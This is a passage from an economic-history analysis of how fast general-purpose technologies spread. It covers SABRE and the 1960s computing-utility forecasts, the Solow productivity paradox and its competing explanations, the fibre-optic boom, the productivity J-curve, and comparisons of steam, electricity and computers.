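The hardware figure comes from Wired's *Forget the Booze. The Mad Men's Best Friend Was SABRE* and the estimate of development work from Airways. Both fit the total, since the remaining $10 million would pay for 400 person-years at $25,000 each. The two computers would have cost less than $6 million at the usual price, so most of the hardware budget must have gone on terminals, storage and communications equipment.

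American set up its own department of programmers to work with IBM. Its reservation agents had to learn a new routine. An agent picked a card for the route, put it into a desk console and pressed buttons for the date and the number of seats. The console sent the request to the computer, which answered in seconds.

SABRE was the most influential computerised reservation system, though not the first, according to the Computer History Museum's *SABRE, American Airlines' computerized reservation system*. IBM built similar systems for Delta and Pan Am, and made the work harder by using three computers that could not run one another's programs, according to *Sabre (travel reservation system)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. American did not give travel agents direct access to SABRE until 1976, or consumers until 1985.

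American agreed to pay for the system long before it worked, so money was not the main obstacle. Most of the 11 years between the conversation and full operation went into planning, designing and programming a kind of system that no business had used before.

### Computing sold like electricity

Greenberger, a professor at MIT, argued in May 1964 that companies would soon sell computing the way power stations sold electricity. Customers would connect to a large central computer by telephone line, and he thought this service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. He described universal credit cards, shopping from a terminal at home, automatic libraries and a stock exchange without human dealers. According to History of Computer Communications, the economist Manley Irwin expected in 1966 that computing centres would serve the general public within a decade.

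The economics looked good because large computers were better value than small ones. Engineers used a rule of thumb known as Grosch's law:

computing power = constant × price²

A computer that cost twice as much would do four times the work, so each calculation would cost half as much. Many small users could share the best machine, which none of them could afford alone.

Engineers let several people share a computer by switching it rapidly between them, which they called time-sharing. The computer ran one person's program for a fraction of a second, stored it and fetched the next person's. In a hypothetical case with 30 users and turns of a fifth of a second, each user gets a turn every 6 seconds. If swapping programs also takes a fifth of a second, the wait doubles to 12 seconds and the computer spends half its time swapping. Greenberger warned that such overheads could raise the real cost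 to several times a simple estimate.

Scientific American's *Information* (1966) reported that Project MAC, MIT's time-sharing experiment, could serve 30 people at once. Its main computer, an improved version of the 7090, cost about $3 million, or $100,000 for each simultaneous user.

Telephone charges added to the expense. In the mid-1960s a daytime call across the United States cost about $2 for three minutes, or $40 an hour. The usual terminal, a teletype, printed ten characters a second, so a page of 3,000 characters took five minutes to print and cost $3.33 in call charges. Users also paid for the line while they were thinking. Local calls were far cheaper, but a company that wanted local customers everywhere needed a computer in every city or expensive leased lines. In 1965 one communications specialist estimated that less than 5 percent of the country's computers, by value, had any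 communications link, and expected the share to reach 60 percent by 1975.

Software caused the longest delays. Agents using SABRE could make only a limited set of requests, but a public computing service had to run any program a customer wrote and keep customers from damaging one another's work. MIT, General Electric and Bell Laboratories published their design for such a system, Multics, in 1965. Bell Laboratories withdrew in early 1969, and MIT did not open Multics to general use on campus until that October. IBM's time-sharing computer, the 360/67, was incompatible with the company's other 360 models, and its time-sharing software was late and slow. Simpler systems did better. Dartmouth College had one running in 1964, and General Electric soon sold a commercial service based on it.

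Businesses nevertheless expected time-sharing to grow rapidly. General Electric forecast that 75 percent of all computers would support it by 1970. *Business Week* predicted that the market would grow from $20 million in 1968 to $2.5 billion within five years, or about 160 percent a year.

By then, small computers had begun to weaken the case for sharing. Suppose an engineering firm could use a time-sharing service for $10 an hour, including telephone calls. A PDP-8 minicomputer cost $18,000, or $3,600 a year over five years, plus perhaps $1,400 a year for maintenance. Buying one would save the firm money if it needed more than 500 hours a year, or about ten hours a week. A model sold for under $10,000 in 1966 lowered that threshold to about 340 hours. The minicomputer had a tiny memory and could not do everything a large machine could, but it was adequate for many laboratories and workshops.

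Bigger turbines kept making central power cheaper than a factory's own engine, while cheaper electronics made it easier for computer users to own a machine. Greenberger had seen several other weaknesses in the comparison between computing and electricity. For example, electricity came through a simple plug, while computers were complicated and remote from most people. In 1967, the management writer Peter Drucker compared the computer to a power station and thought most of the money would be in the appliances that used it, as it had been with electricity (reproduced in Infostory's *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)*, 2016).

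### The shortage of programmers

When IBM introduced its first large scientific computer, the 701, in the early 1950s, only 18 customers ordered one. Each had to send mathematicians to New York for weeks to learn to program it. Blair Smith, who sold the 701, recalled that other customers would hire these people away for 25 percent more pay. Aircraft companies were also paying to write nearly identical programs for calculating the stress on a plane. Smith persuaded the customers to meet in 1952, and they began to share programs and agreed to stop poaching staff.

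The shortage grew as computers spread. In 1967 *Fortune* reported that the United States needed 50,000 more programmers. Universities had only just begun to teach computing, so employers chose trainees by aptitude tests and taught them on the job. Nobody could double the number of experienced programmers in a year, even though a manufacturer could double its output of computers by building another factory.

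Adding people to a project did not always help either. In a team where everyone may need to consult everyone else,

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

IBM put about 5,000 person-years into the operating system for its System/360 computers, more than ten times the work that went into SABRE, and delivered it late. Fred Brooks, who had managed the project, later concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Larger teams are harder to coordinate partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of people. Ten programmers form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

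In October 1968 about 50 specialists met in Garmisch, Germany, for a conference sponsored by NATO's Science Committee. The organisers chose the title "software engineering" to provoke discussion, because it implied that programmers lacked the tested methods of other engineers. Many participants described large systems that were late, over budget and full of errors. Others objected to talk of a crisis because thousands of ordinary payroll and accounting programs worked well. Doug McIlroy of Bell Laboratories proposed that programmers build from catalogues of standard parts, as other industries did. The conference established that the problem was serious, but the complaints mostly concerned the largest and newest kinds of system.

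Finished programs also became a sunk cost that tied companies to the computers they already used. A company could return a rented computer at short notice, but its programs might not run on another model. IBM therefore cut the rent on old machines for three or four months while customers moved to the 360, and RCA offered hardware that ran programs written for older IBM models.

### Forecasts that were early and forecasts that were mistaken

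| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated price quotes for unlisted shares (a proposal Greenberger described in 1964) | no date | The Nasdaq market opened in 1971 |
| A computer as world chess champion (Simon, 1957) | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| On-line computing as common as the telephone in 1964 (Greenberger, 1964) | 2000 | About 42 percent of American homes had internet access in 2000; about 80 percent had a telephone in 1964 |
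| Machines capable of any human work (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | No machine came close by 1980 |
| Almost no new private jobs outside services (Triple Revolution, 1964) | already happening | The economy added about 12 million jobs from 1964 to 1969, most of them private |

Greenberger's forecast was the best of these. He was right about most of the services and only somewhat early about how many people would use them, but he expected a few giant utilities to provide them, and most households instead bought their own computers. Cheaper communications and electronics could have brought those services sooner, so this delay resembles the wait for power lines. His hope that computers would put the United States "within an arm's length" of a stable economy was a different kind of mistake, because it assumed better information would be enough to control booms and slumps.

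The memorandum was wrong about what the machines could do, as well as about timing. It repeated a statement by the Secretary of Labor that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high school diploma. Computers in 1964 could calculate far faster than any graduate, but they could not hold a conversation, tidy a stockroom or deal with an unusual complaint. Most office and factory jobs included some such work, so a machine that did only the routine part changed the job and often left a person to do the rest.

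Simon similarly inferred general ability from narrow successes, although he was right that machines would struggle with physical work. Manufacturing experts kept making the same forecast with later dates. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) reproduces a survey in which the typical respondent expected complete factories to run automatically by 1985.

More spending on the computers of 1960 would not have met Simon's deadline, because nobody knew how to write the programs. John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs more than a huge project, and that "you want the Einsteins first". Researchers had become more cautious by then. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 percent thought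 they would take more than 50.

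## Business computers and the productivity paradox, 1970 to 2005

Some forecasters of the 1960s expected computers to raise output so fast that there would be too little work left. Over the next two decades American businesses bought more and more computers, but productivity growth fell. Robert Solow pointed this out in July 1987, in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book on American manufacturing. The book described programmable machines as a revolution but deliberately offered no evidence that they had changed productivity growth. Solow replied, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the productivity paradox.

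From 1948 to 1973 American output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year and total factor productivity (TFP) by 1.9 percent, according to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*. After 1973 these rates fell to 1.1 and 0.2 percent. Most other rich countries slowed down too. About a quarter of American workers used a computer in mid-1987 and half did a decade later, according to The New York Review of Books, but productivity growth had still not recovered by 1996. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that output per hour grew by 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point less than from 1972 to 1988.

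Economists were asking both why so much spending on computers had added so little to growth and why productivity growth had dropped after 1973, when few firms owned a computer. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, called the slowdown "a problem, but not a computer problem".

### Too little computer capital

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, gave the simplest answer to the first question, which was that computers were still a very small part of the economy's capital. Daniel Sichel later estimated that between 1987 and 1993 computer hardware earned 0.9 percent of national income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Weighting each growth rate by its share of income gives a combined contribution of

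0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 = 0.26 percentage points a year

Jorgenson and Stiroh (1995) used a similar method. Triplett compares the two sets of estimates for hardware alone.

| Period | Growth of output per year | Computers' contribution, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–79 | 3.42% | 0.09 | Oliner and Sichel |
| 1980–92 | 2.27% | 0.21 | Oliner and Sichel |
| 1979–85 | 2.35% | 0.15 | Jorgenson and Stiroh |
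| 1985–90 | 3.09% | 0.14 | Jorgenson and Stiroh |
| 1990–96 | 2.36% | 0.12 | Jorgenson and Stiroh |

Even when Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned far higher returns than other capital, the estimated contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points. Computers made up about 14 percent of firms' equipment investment in 1997, but firms replaced them after a few years, so they remained 2 percent of business capital or less.

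Other figures from Jorgenson and Stiroh seem to give a different picture. David and Wright use them to show that computers' share of the services American businesses got from their equipment rose from 0.56 percent in 1979 to 4.9 percent in 1985, 13.8 percent in 1990 and 18.4 percent in 1992. They also give a 1979 share of 1.5 percent for a wider class that includes other office machines, and they do not make clear which class the later figures cover. The 18.4 percent appears to cover computers alone, because David writes that the share grew by 26.4 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, reaching just under 38 percent. That growth rate fits a starting share of 0.56 percent, whereas a start at 1.5 percent would imply growth of only about 20 percent a year.

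This figure still cannot be used as the share in the growth-accounting equation, because it leaves out buildings and land and uses constant prices, which probably value the computers of 1992 at the higher prices of an earlier year. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that equipment earns 12 percent of national income, all capital earns 40 percent, and the stock of computers grows by 17 percent a year.

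| Measure of computers' share | Implied share of national income | Contribution to yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56% of equipment services, 1979 | 0.07% | 0.01 points |
| 18.4% of equipment services, 1992 | 2.2% | 0.38 points |
| 1.8% of all capital services, 1993 | 0.7% | 0.12 points |

The last row uses Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate of computers' share of all capital services, and its result matches the 0.12 points they published. The 18.4 percent figure therefore seems to overstate computers' contribution about threefold. Even 0.38 points would be less than a quarter of the 1.7-point fall in TFP growth.

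The small stock of computer capital convincingly explains why computers added little to growth, but it does not explain the productivity slowdown. When a firm replaces clerks with cheaper computers, output per hour rises, but total factor productivity (TFP) does not have to, because the firm is using more capital. David accepts Sichel's arithmetic but objects that it leaves the collapse of TFP growth unexplained.

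### Output that statisticians missed

Griliches suggested that the gains were real but had occurred in industries whose output is hard to measure. More than 70 percent of private computer investment was in trade, finance, insurance, real estate and other services. For example, an airline that takes telephone bookings all night gives its customers a better service, but national accounts record only the tickets it sells.

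Better measurement would not always raise estimates of productivity. Triplett cites research on cash machines, which handled a transaction for about half the cost of a human teller. Customers then made about twice as many withdrawals, each smaller, so banks saved almost nothing. Customers gained convenience, but banks usually didn't charge for it. Other researchers, using what Triplett considers a more sensible measure of banking output, found that total factor productivity in banking had fallen during a period when official figures showed output per hour rising sharply.

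Measurement error can explain a slowdown only if the error grows. Hard-to-measure industries produced 49.6 percent of private output between 1947 and 1969 and 59.7 percent between 1969 and 1990. If statisticians understated these industries' growth by 2 percentage points a year throughout, the error in the national figure would rise from about 1.0 to 1.2 points. That increase would account for 0.2 points of a slowdown of more than one point. David reports a more careful calculation in which mismeasurement explains only 12 percent of the slowdown, even under deliberately extreme assumptions.

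David thinks new products are a more promising source of error, because statisticians are slow to add them to price indexes and so miss the steep price cuts of their early years. From data on American supermarkets, he estimates that new products rose from about 9 percent of the average store's range in the mid-1970s to 46 percent in 1992, assuming that stores stocked half of all new products. Triplett used supermarkets to argue the opposite, pointing out that the number of products in an average store quadrupled between 1948 and 1972 but only doubled between 1972 and 1994. David replies that growth in the total doesn't reflect products that replace old ones. That is true, but many of the replacements may have been new flavours and package sizes of little value to shoppers.

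Triplett concludes that poor measurement probably hid some of the benefit from computers. He doubts that it caused the slowdown in productivity growth, because such errors build up gradually and the slowdown was abrupt.

### Wasted spending

Companies may also have wasted much of the money. In 1998 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that firms abandoned 42 percent of their information-technology projects before completion, and that about half of all projects fell short of chief executives' expectations. The American tax authority spent more than $3 billion on a new system that failed. Employees lost time learning new versions of programs that already did what they needed. David notes that support, training and time spent solving problems could bring a business's cost of owning a personal computer to ten times the purchase price.

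Studies of individual companies make it unlikely that firms were generally wasting their money on computers. In *Computers and Economic Growth*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 367 large American firms to estimate how output varied with computers, other capital and labour. According to David, early studies of this kind found surprisingly high returns on computers. The returns were high partly because computers lose value quickly. If prices for equivalent machines fall by 20 percent a year, a computer has to earn about 30 percent a year to match a building that earns 10 percent and keeps its value.

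But a gain for one company may be a loss for another. Triplett cites a study of the stock exchange which found that faster information mostly changed which traders made money, without increasing the total. Computers could therefore have been profitable for their owners while adding less to the economy as a whole.

### The dynamo and the computer

In 1990 Paul David proposed that computers were following the path of the electric dynamo. Offices, like American factories before the 1920s, may have bought the machines before reorganising their work.

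Part of his argument is a calculation for a hypothetical new method that halves a firm's costs and whose adoption follows an S-shaped curve, rising by 5 percentage points a year at its steepest.

contribution to productivity growth = cost saving × yearly rise in adoption ÷ (1 − cost saving × share adopted)

When 10 percent of firms have adopted the method, it adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This rises to a peak of 3.4 points a year when about 59 percent have adopted it. A technology can therefore spread fast for years while having only a modest effect on national productivity, even if every adopter benefits immediately.

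The other part is reorganisation. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt followed 600 large firms from 1987 to 1994. Firms that added computers increased their output within a year, and in the version published in 2003, the computers' contribution was up to five times larger over five to seven years. Faster machines alone would have raised output at once, so the delay suggests that the firms were also changing jobs and procedures. Other research found that the unusually high returns on computers largely disappeared after allowing for the skilled staff, training and reorganisation that firms had also paid for. Early studies had credited the results of this spending to computers.

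In a 2000 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt described a maker of medical products that had installed flexible, computer-controlled machinery. Its workers had learned on the old equipment to avoid stopping production to change products, and they continued to do so even though the new machinery's main advantage was its ability to switch between products.

David and Wright think the personal computer made reorganisation less likely. In the 1970s some manufacturers sold systems designed for one job, such as producing legal forms or insurance documents. In the mid-1980s most buyers switched to personal computers, which could run many more programs. Employees used them to make better-looking reports, but usually within the existing organisation. Many companies also kept their mainframes and used personal computers as expensive terminals, much as factory owners had added motors to their steam equipment.

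Triplett objects that the price of computers fell far faster than that of electricity. By his estimate, computing power in the late 1990s cost less than 1/2,000 of what it had when commercial computers first went on sale. Firms therefore scrapped their mechanical calculators quickly, while many mills went on using water and steam. David answers that users also pay for software. By Sichel's estimate, the real combined price of computer services fell 7.9 percent a year between 1987 and 1993, while the real price of electricity fell 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920. Triplett has the better argument about old equipment, which did little to hold computers back. But David's main point still holds, because cheap hardware does not make a department easier to reorganise.

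The numerical match between computers and factory motors is weaker than it looks because it depends on an extrapolation. David compares growth of 26.4 percent a year in computers' share of equipment services with growth of 26.2 percent in the equivalent share for factory motors from 1899 to 1914. But his 1997 figure for computers extrapolates the trend of 1990 to 1992, and the estimates for 1979 to 1992 alone imply growth of about 31 percent a year.

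David and Wright warned in 1999 against using the analogy as a forecast. They thought it had been reasonable to say in 1990 that disappointment was premature, but they distinguished this from predicting that the spread of computers "must eventually cause a surge of productivity growth". The outcome would depend on what companies and governments did next. They also saw hopeful signs, including hand-held scanners designed for particular jobs and networks that connected personal computers with company records.

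### The acceleration after 1995

From 1995, American output per hour grew about 1.25 percentage points a year faster than during the long slowdown, according to *Measuring Capital in the New Economy*. Computer prices fell by nearly 28 percent a year between 1995 and 1998, and businesses responded by buying many more computers. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) estimate that hardware added 0.46 points a year to growth in these years, and software and communications equipment another 0.30. When Oliner and Sichel revisited their earlier study in 2000, they still thought the old paradox had come from unrealistic expectations, but they now found that computers had a large effect.

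Computers can raise national productivity by increasing the capital available to each worker and through efficiency gains in the businesses that make them. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of a one-percentage-point increase in productivity growth in the late 1990s to information technology. Its use accounted for nearly half a point, and progress in making computers and chips for about a quarter of a point.

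In the 1980s, the computer-making sector supplied less than 3 percent of private output but a third of American growth in total factor productivity (TFP), according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that TFP gains in the late 1990s were still concentrated in the production of computers and semiconductors. Meade notes that they found no large increase in TFP in finance or business services, which used computers heavily.

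This does not fit the dynamo analogy well. In the 1920s, productivity growth accelerated in nearly every branch of manufacturing, most of which made no electrical equipment. If reorganised offices had driven the surge of the late 1990s, TFP should have risen most clearly among heavy users of computers. Later data fit the analogy better. Productivity in retail and wholesale trade improved strongly, and national productivity growth stayed high until about 2004, although technology spending had slumped after 2000. Firms may have been learning to use the technology they had already bought, but weak hiring and pressure to cut costs after the 2001 recession could also have raised output per hour.

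The fast growth lasted about ten years. The economist Robert Gordon, in a 2016 book on American growth, put TFP growth at 1.89 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 percent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40 percent over the following decade. He argues that computers and the internet gave productivity one temporary boost, which was largely over once offices and shops had switched to them. Syverson (2022), in the talk *The Productivity J-Curve*, found that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 rich countries.

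Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to explain how this can happen. Workplaces became more productive as they installed electric light. Once they all had it, they kept the gain, but productivity growth returned to its earlier rate. Growth stays high only if the technology keeps improving and users keep finding new uses for it. Computers did keep improving after 2004, so Gordon's view is right only if the later improvements were worth less to businesses than the first ones.

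### Fibre-optic cables ahead of their users

Investors in the late 1990s expected much more. Telecommunications companies built long-distance fibre-optic networks across the United States between 1998 and 2001 because they assumed internet traffic would grow explosively. Odlyzko estimated the real investment in this boom at about $150 billion, or 1.5 percent of GDP, and thought that about $100 billion spent on long-distance fibre was largely wasted.

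Executives at WorldCom, which owned one of the largest internet networks, said that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold each year. Global Crossing, a competitor, reported growth closer to a doubling each year, which Odlyzko's research supported. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by almost 2,000 and the second by 8. A company that built enough capacity for the first rate would use less than half a percent of it if traffic grew at the second.

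Most households could not have used the new long-distance capacity. According to Department of Commerce surveys, about 4 percent of American homes had a fast internet connection in 2000 and about 20 percent in 2003. Other homes with internet access used an ordinary telephone line at up to 56,000 bits a second, so a song took about ten minutes to download. One fibre carrying 10 billion bits a second could serve almost 180,000 such connections at full speed. Faster home connections required work on each neighbourhood's lines and new equipment in every home, whereas one long-distance cable served everyone at both ends.

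Investors had plenty of money and put too much of it into one part of the network. As in Britain's Railway Mania, insiders could see the lack of demand before investors did. Odlyzko says they could see it in 2001, and that creative accounting delayed the financial collapse until 2002.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics count computers as investment but treat most of the cost of reorganising around them as an ordinary expense. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) shows how this can make measured productivity too low at first and too high later.

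A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In the second and third years, ten of them stop making goods and design new procedures, which are worth as much as the 20 units they could have made. From the fourth year, all 100 make goods again and the procedures add 5 units a year to output, enough to provide a normal return and cover the procedures' loss of value over time.

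| | Year 1 | Years 2 and 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| New procedures produced (uncounted) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Work by the staff | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the procedures (uncounted) | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Productivity with everything counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A statistician who sees only goods and workers records a 10 percent fall and then a rise of nearly 17 percent. With the procedures counted, the firm was equally productive throughout. It saved part of its output in the second and third years and earned a return on the savings afterwards. For a whole economy the relationship is roughly

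measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − i × extra growth of uncounted investment + u × extra growth of uncounted capital

Here i is uncounted investment as a share of full output, and u is the share of income that uncounted capital earns. "Extra" means faster than counted output or counted inputs. When a new technology arrives, uncounted investment jumps while the stock of uncounted capital is still small, so measured growth is too low. Later the stock grows faster than new investment, so measured growth is too high.

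Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for intangible capital related to computer hardware and software, American TFP was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed. Spread over forty years, that would be just under 0.4 percentage points of growth a year. They infer the size of the uncounted capital largely from the stock market, where investors value some firms at much more than their counted assets.

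Stock prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' optimism, which was high for technology companies in 1999. A more serious objection is that economists can use unmeasured capital to explain almost any path of productivity, attributing slow growth to hidden investment and fast growth to its returns. Testing the idea requires separate evidence of what firms spent and when they benefited. Brynjolfsson and Hitt provide some of this evidence with their finding that gains from computers grew over several years, but they studied only large firms.

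The J-curve may explain why official figures left out some of what firms were building in the 1980s and 1990s, but the slowdown that prompted Solow's remark must have had other causes. To account for the slowdown of 1.7 percentage points a year from 1973 to 1987, yearly uncounted investment would have had to rise by more than a fifth of national output. Computer hardware and software together still earned less than 2 percent of national income around 1990, so reorganisation on that scale is not credible.

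## What set the pace in each case, and where the cases differ

Each technology had a different main obstacle. Britain's early steam engines burned too much coal, and railways and rural electricity needed lines before anyone could use them. American factories waited for cheap power and then had to change their layouts, while offices bought computers long before they changed how they worked. Delays of several decades were common, but their length depends on which start and end dates are chosen, and they have not shortened steadily.

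### The cases side by side

The table shows how much each of the four brakes slowed each technology. The ratings are rough judgements, and a dash means good evidence is missing. Half adoption is measured in horsepower, mileage, homes or workers, depending on which records exist.

| Case | First commercial use | Half adoption | First clear national effect | Prediction | Finance | Missing network | Sunk capital | Reorganisation |
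|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, Britain | 1712 | 1830, of steam and water power | 1850–70 | Would replace other power (no date) | – | Weak | – | – |
| Steam engines, American factories and mills | Before 1776 | 1860s, of steam and water power | – | Some expected steam to cost too much | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Railways, Britain | 1830 | 1860, of 1914 mileage | 1830–50 | Returns of 10–15 percent | Weak in booms | Strong | Moderate for freight | – |
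| Railroads, America | 1830 | By 1880, of 1890 mileage | – | – | Moderate | Strong | – | Moderate |
| Electricity, American homes | 1882 | By 1930 in towns, 1940s on farms | – | Light for all of lower Manhattan (1878) | Strong on farms | Strong | – | Weak |
| Electric motors, American factories | 1883 | 1919, of power capacity | 1919–29 | A motor on even small machines "soon" (1904) | – | Strong until about 1917 | Moderate | Strong |
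| Computers, American businesses | 1954 | About 1997, of workers | 1995–2004 | Machines able to do any job by 1980 (1960) | Weak | Moderate | Weak | Strong |

The tests for a national effect also differ. Steam and railways pass if they added at least 0.1 percentage points a year to British growth in Crafts's estimates. Electric motors and computers must coincide with a visible surge in productivity. This test is harder to meet, so their delays look longer.

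British steam was the slowest case, and the four brakes explain little of its delay. Steam power was still expensive in 1830, so many mill owners would have kept their water wheels even if they could have borrowed easily and had not already spent money on a dam.

British railways affected growth soonest, when at most a third of the eventual network existed. Passengers could benefit from a new line just by buying a ticket, whereas a factory owner who bought an electric motor had to move machines, retrain workers and perhaps put up a new building to get most of the gain.

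American manufacturing productivity surged at about the time electric motors reached half of factory power, and national productivity surged at about the time half of workers used a computer. Edquist and Henrekson (2006) report in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* that David thought factory electrification had to pass 50 percent before productivity could surge. Two cases are weak evidence for a threshold, especially since the two shares measure different things, horsepower and workers. Factories near hydropower also seem to have gained from electricity by 1900, when motors supplied only about 5 percent of factory power nationally.

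### Money, old equipment and new ways of working

Finance was plentiful during Britain's railway boom but scarce for electrifying American farms. British investors agreed to fund thousands of miles of railway that companies never built, whereas few lenders would finance power lines to American farms until the federal government did. Even in the American case, cheaper line designs reduced a typical farm's bill more than the government's low interest rate did.

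Easy money let railway companies in the 1840s and fibre-optic companies around 2000 build far ahead of demand, but it could not create that demand. A lack of finance was most damaging where someone had to build a long line to a few scattered users before earning anything. It did little to slow the adoption of business computers, which most early users rented.

Kishtainy argues that every general-purpose technology required reorganisation: steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed production lines, and computing reshaped administration. The argument is less convincing for steam, because water-powered mills had already brought spinners into factories. American flour and lumber mills were also slow to switch to steam, even though steam engines drove the same machinery as water power.

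Sunk capital also helped canals compete with railways. A company that had already dug its canal could cut its charges to little more than its running costs and keep its freight. This is probably partly why freight moved to British railways more slowly than passengers did.

The evidence that steam engines slowed the adoption of electric motors is mixed. Edquist and Henrekson found that British coal mines and cotton mills, which had adopted steam early, electrified much more slowly than shipyards and chemical works. They suspect that owners were protecting their investment in engines. But they also cite research showing that in the United States, the industries that switched fastest to electricity had been heavy users of steam.

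Power prices may explain this contrast. Ristuccia and Solomou calculate in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* that British manufacturers paid about 50 percent more for electricity in 1935 than American ones. If the gap was similar earlier, a British mill owner had less reason than an American one to scrap an engine of the same age. Coal mines also had cheap fuel on site.

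### Followers and pioneers

A country that starts late can adopt a technology faster than the pioneer did. In 1840 the United States and Britain had more than 80 percent of the world's steam power, by Edquist and Henrekson's rough figures. By 1896 their share had fallen to 48 percent, and Germany's capacity had grown by 9.9 percent a year. In Sweden, the capacity of electric motors in industry rose more than twentyfold between 1906 and 1937.

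Japan was much slower than the United States to adopt steam and motor ships, but as quick to adopt twentieth-century inventions. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examines when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies. In an earlier version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), Japan's steam and motor ships followed the pattern of a country that had started in 1901, while the American pattern implied a start in 1813. Japan adopted the basic oxygen furnace, a new method of steelmaking, five years sooner than other rich countries.

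The date for ships is unreliable, because the Second World War destroyed most of Japan's merchant fleet and the model fits the Japanese figures badly. But Japan's income per person supports the general picture. It rose from 42 percent of the average for today's rich countries in 1870 to 126 percent in 1980.

British factories installed electric motors almost as widely as American ones, with a lag of only about five years, but used them much less intensively. Ristuccia and Solomou measured the electricity used per factory worker in Britain, France, Germany and Japan. By the early 1920s these countries had reached the American level of about 1907, and by the mid-1930s the level of 1920, so they were still about 15 years behind. For much of the period, an American worker used three times as much electricity as a European one.

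### Where the count starts

The length of each delay depends heavily on the start date a historian chooses. The table gives the number of years until each technology began to have a clear national effect.

| Effect | Early start | Middle start | Late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, 1850 | Newcomen's engine, 1712: 138 years | Watt's patent, 1769: 81 years | Lancashire boiler, early 1840s: under 10 years |
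| Electricity, 1919 | Pearl Street, 1882: 37 years | Niagara Falls, 1895: 24 years | Cheaper power, 1914–17: 2 to 5 years |
| Computers, 1995 | Transistor, 1947: 48 years | First business computer, 1954: 41 years | Microprocessor, 1971: 24 years |

Niagara was the first very large alternating-current supply. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of the electrical era to 1894, close to Niagara's date, and the start of the information-technology era to 1971. Counted from these years, the delays are almost identical, at 25 years for electricity and 24 for computing. Counted from Pearl Street and the first business computer, the delay for computing is slightly longer.

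The delay will always look short if the count starts when the last obstacle disappeared. The figure of two to five years does show that American manufacturing changed quickly once power was cheap. But building large stations and long lines had taken most of the previous three decades, and that work was part of the delay. Engineers had also been learning to use motors since the 1880s, so a country with cheap power and no such experience might have taken longer.

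The end dates are also uncertain. Edquist and Henrekson estimate the delay after high-pressure steam at 20 to 40 years, apparently because they use an end date later than 1850.

The usual end date for electricity depends on a disputed estimate. In *Growth accounting in economic history*, Crafts and Woltjer (2021) put electricity's direct contribution to American growth at 0.14 percentage points a year in the 1920s and 0.20 points from 1929 to 1941. The contribution peaks in the 1920s only when they add 0.23 points for spillovers, the gains from redesigned factories. For that addition they follow a method used by David, who compared 15 industries and found that growth in one class of motors explained about a quarter of the variation in how much their productivity growth accelerated. Without the spillovers, the largest effect came after 1929, at least 47 years after Pearl Street.

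Steam took a long time to change society, whichever reasonable date is used for its invention. For electricity and computing, the evidence supports no estimate of the delay more precise than about 25 to 50 years.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Historians study steam, electricity and computers because they eventually had large effects. Edquist and Henrekson criticise the idea of a general-purpose technology for "ex post bias", because economists apply the label after seeing the results. Ristuccia and Solomou cite Alexander Field's survey of eleven published lists of such technologies, in which only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on every list.

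The table includes only technologies that became important, so every delay in it ended. This makes it a poor guide to whether a new technology will succeed. The public computing utility of the 1960s also had capable supporters, working machines and optimistic forecasts, but in its planned form it lost to small computers. An observer in 1968 could not have told from slow progress alone whether it would eventually succeed, as electric power did after 1900, or fail.

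Long delays may look more common than they are because historians are drawn to slow successes, which are puzzling. Mansfield's study of 12 more ordinary innovations supports this suspicion, since half the firms in an industry adopted each one within 1 to 15 years. However, these innovations had also succeeded, and most were probably easier to fit into an existing plant.

Economists have also drawn most of the evidence on electricity from its greatest success, the United States. Ristuccia and Solomou looked for the American productivity surge in other countries. British and Japanese factory productivity accelerated more gradually across the 1920s and 1930s. French productivity grew quickly in the 1920s and then stagnated. German output per worker grew by 2.1 percent a year before 1913 and 2.8 percent from 1925 to 1938, a rise too small to distinguish from ordinary swings.

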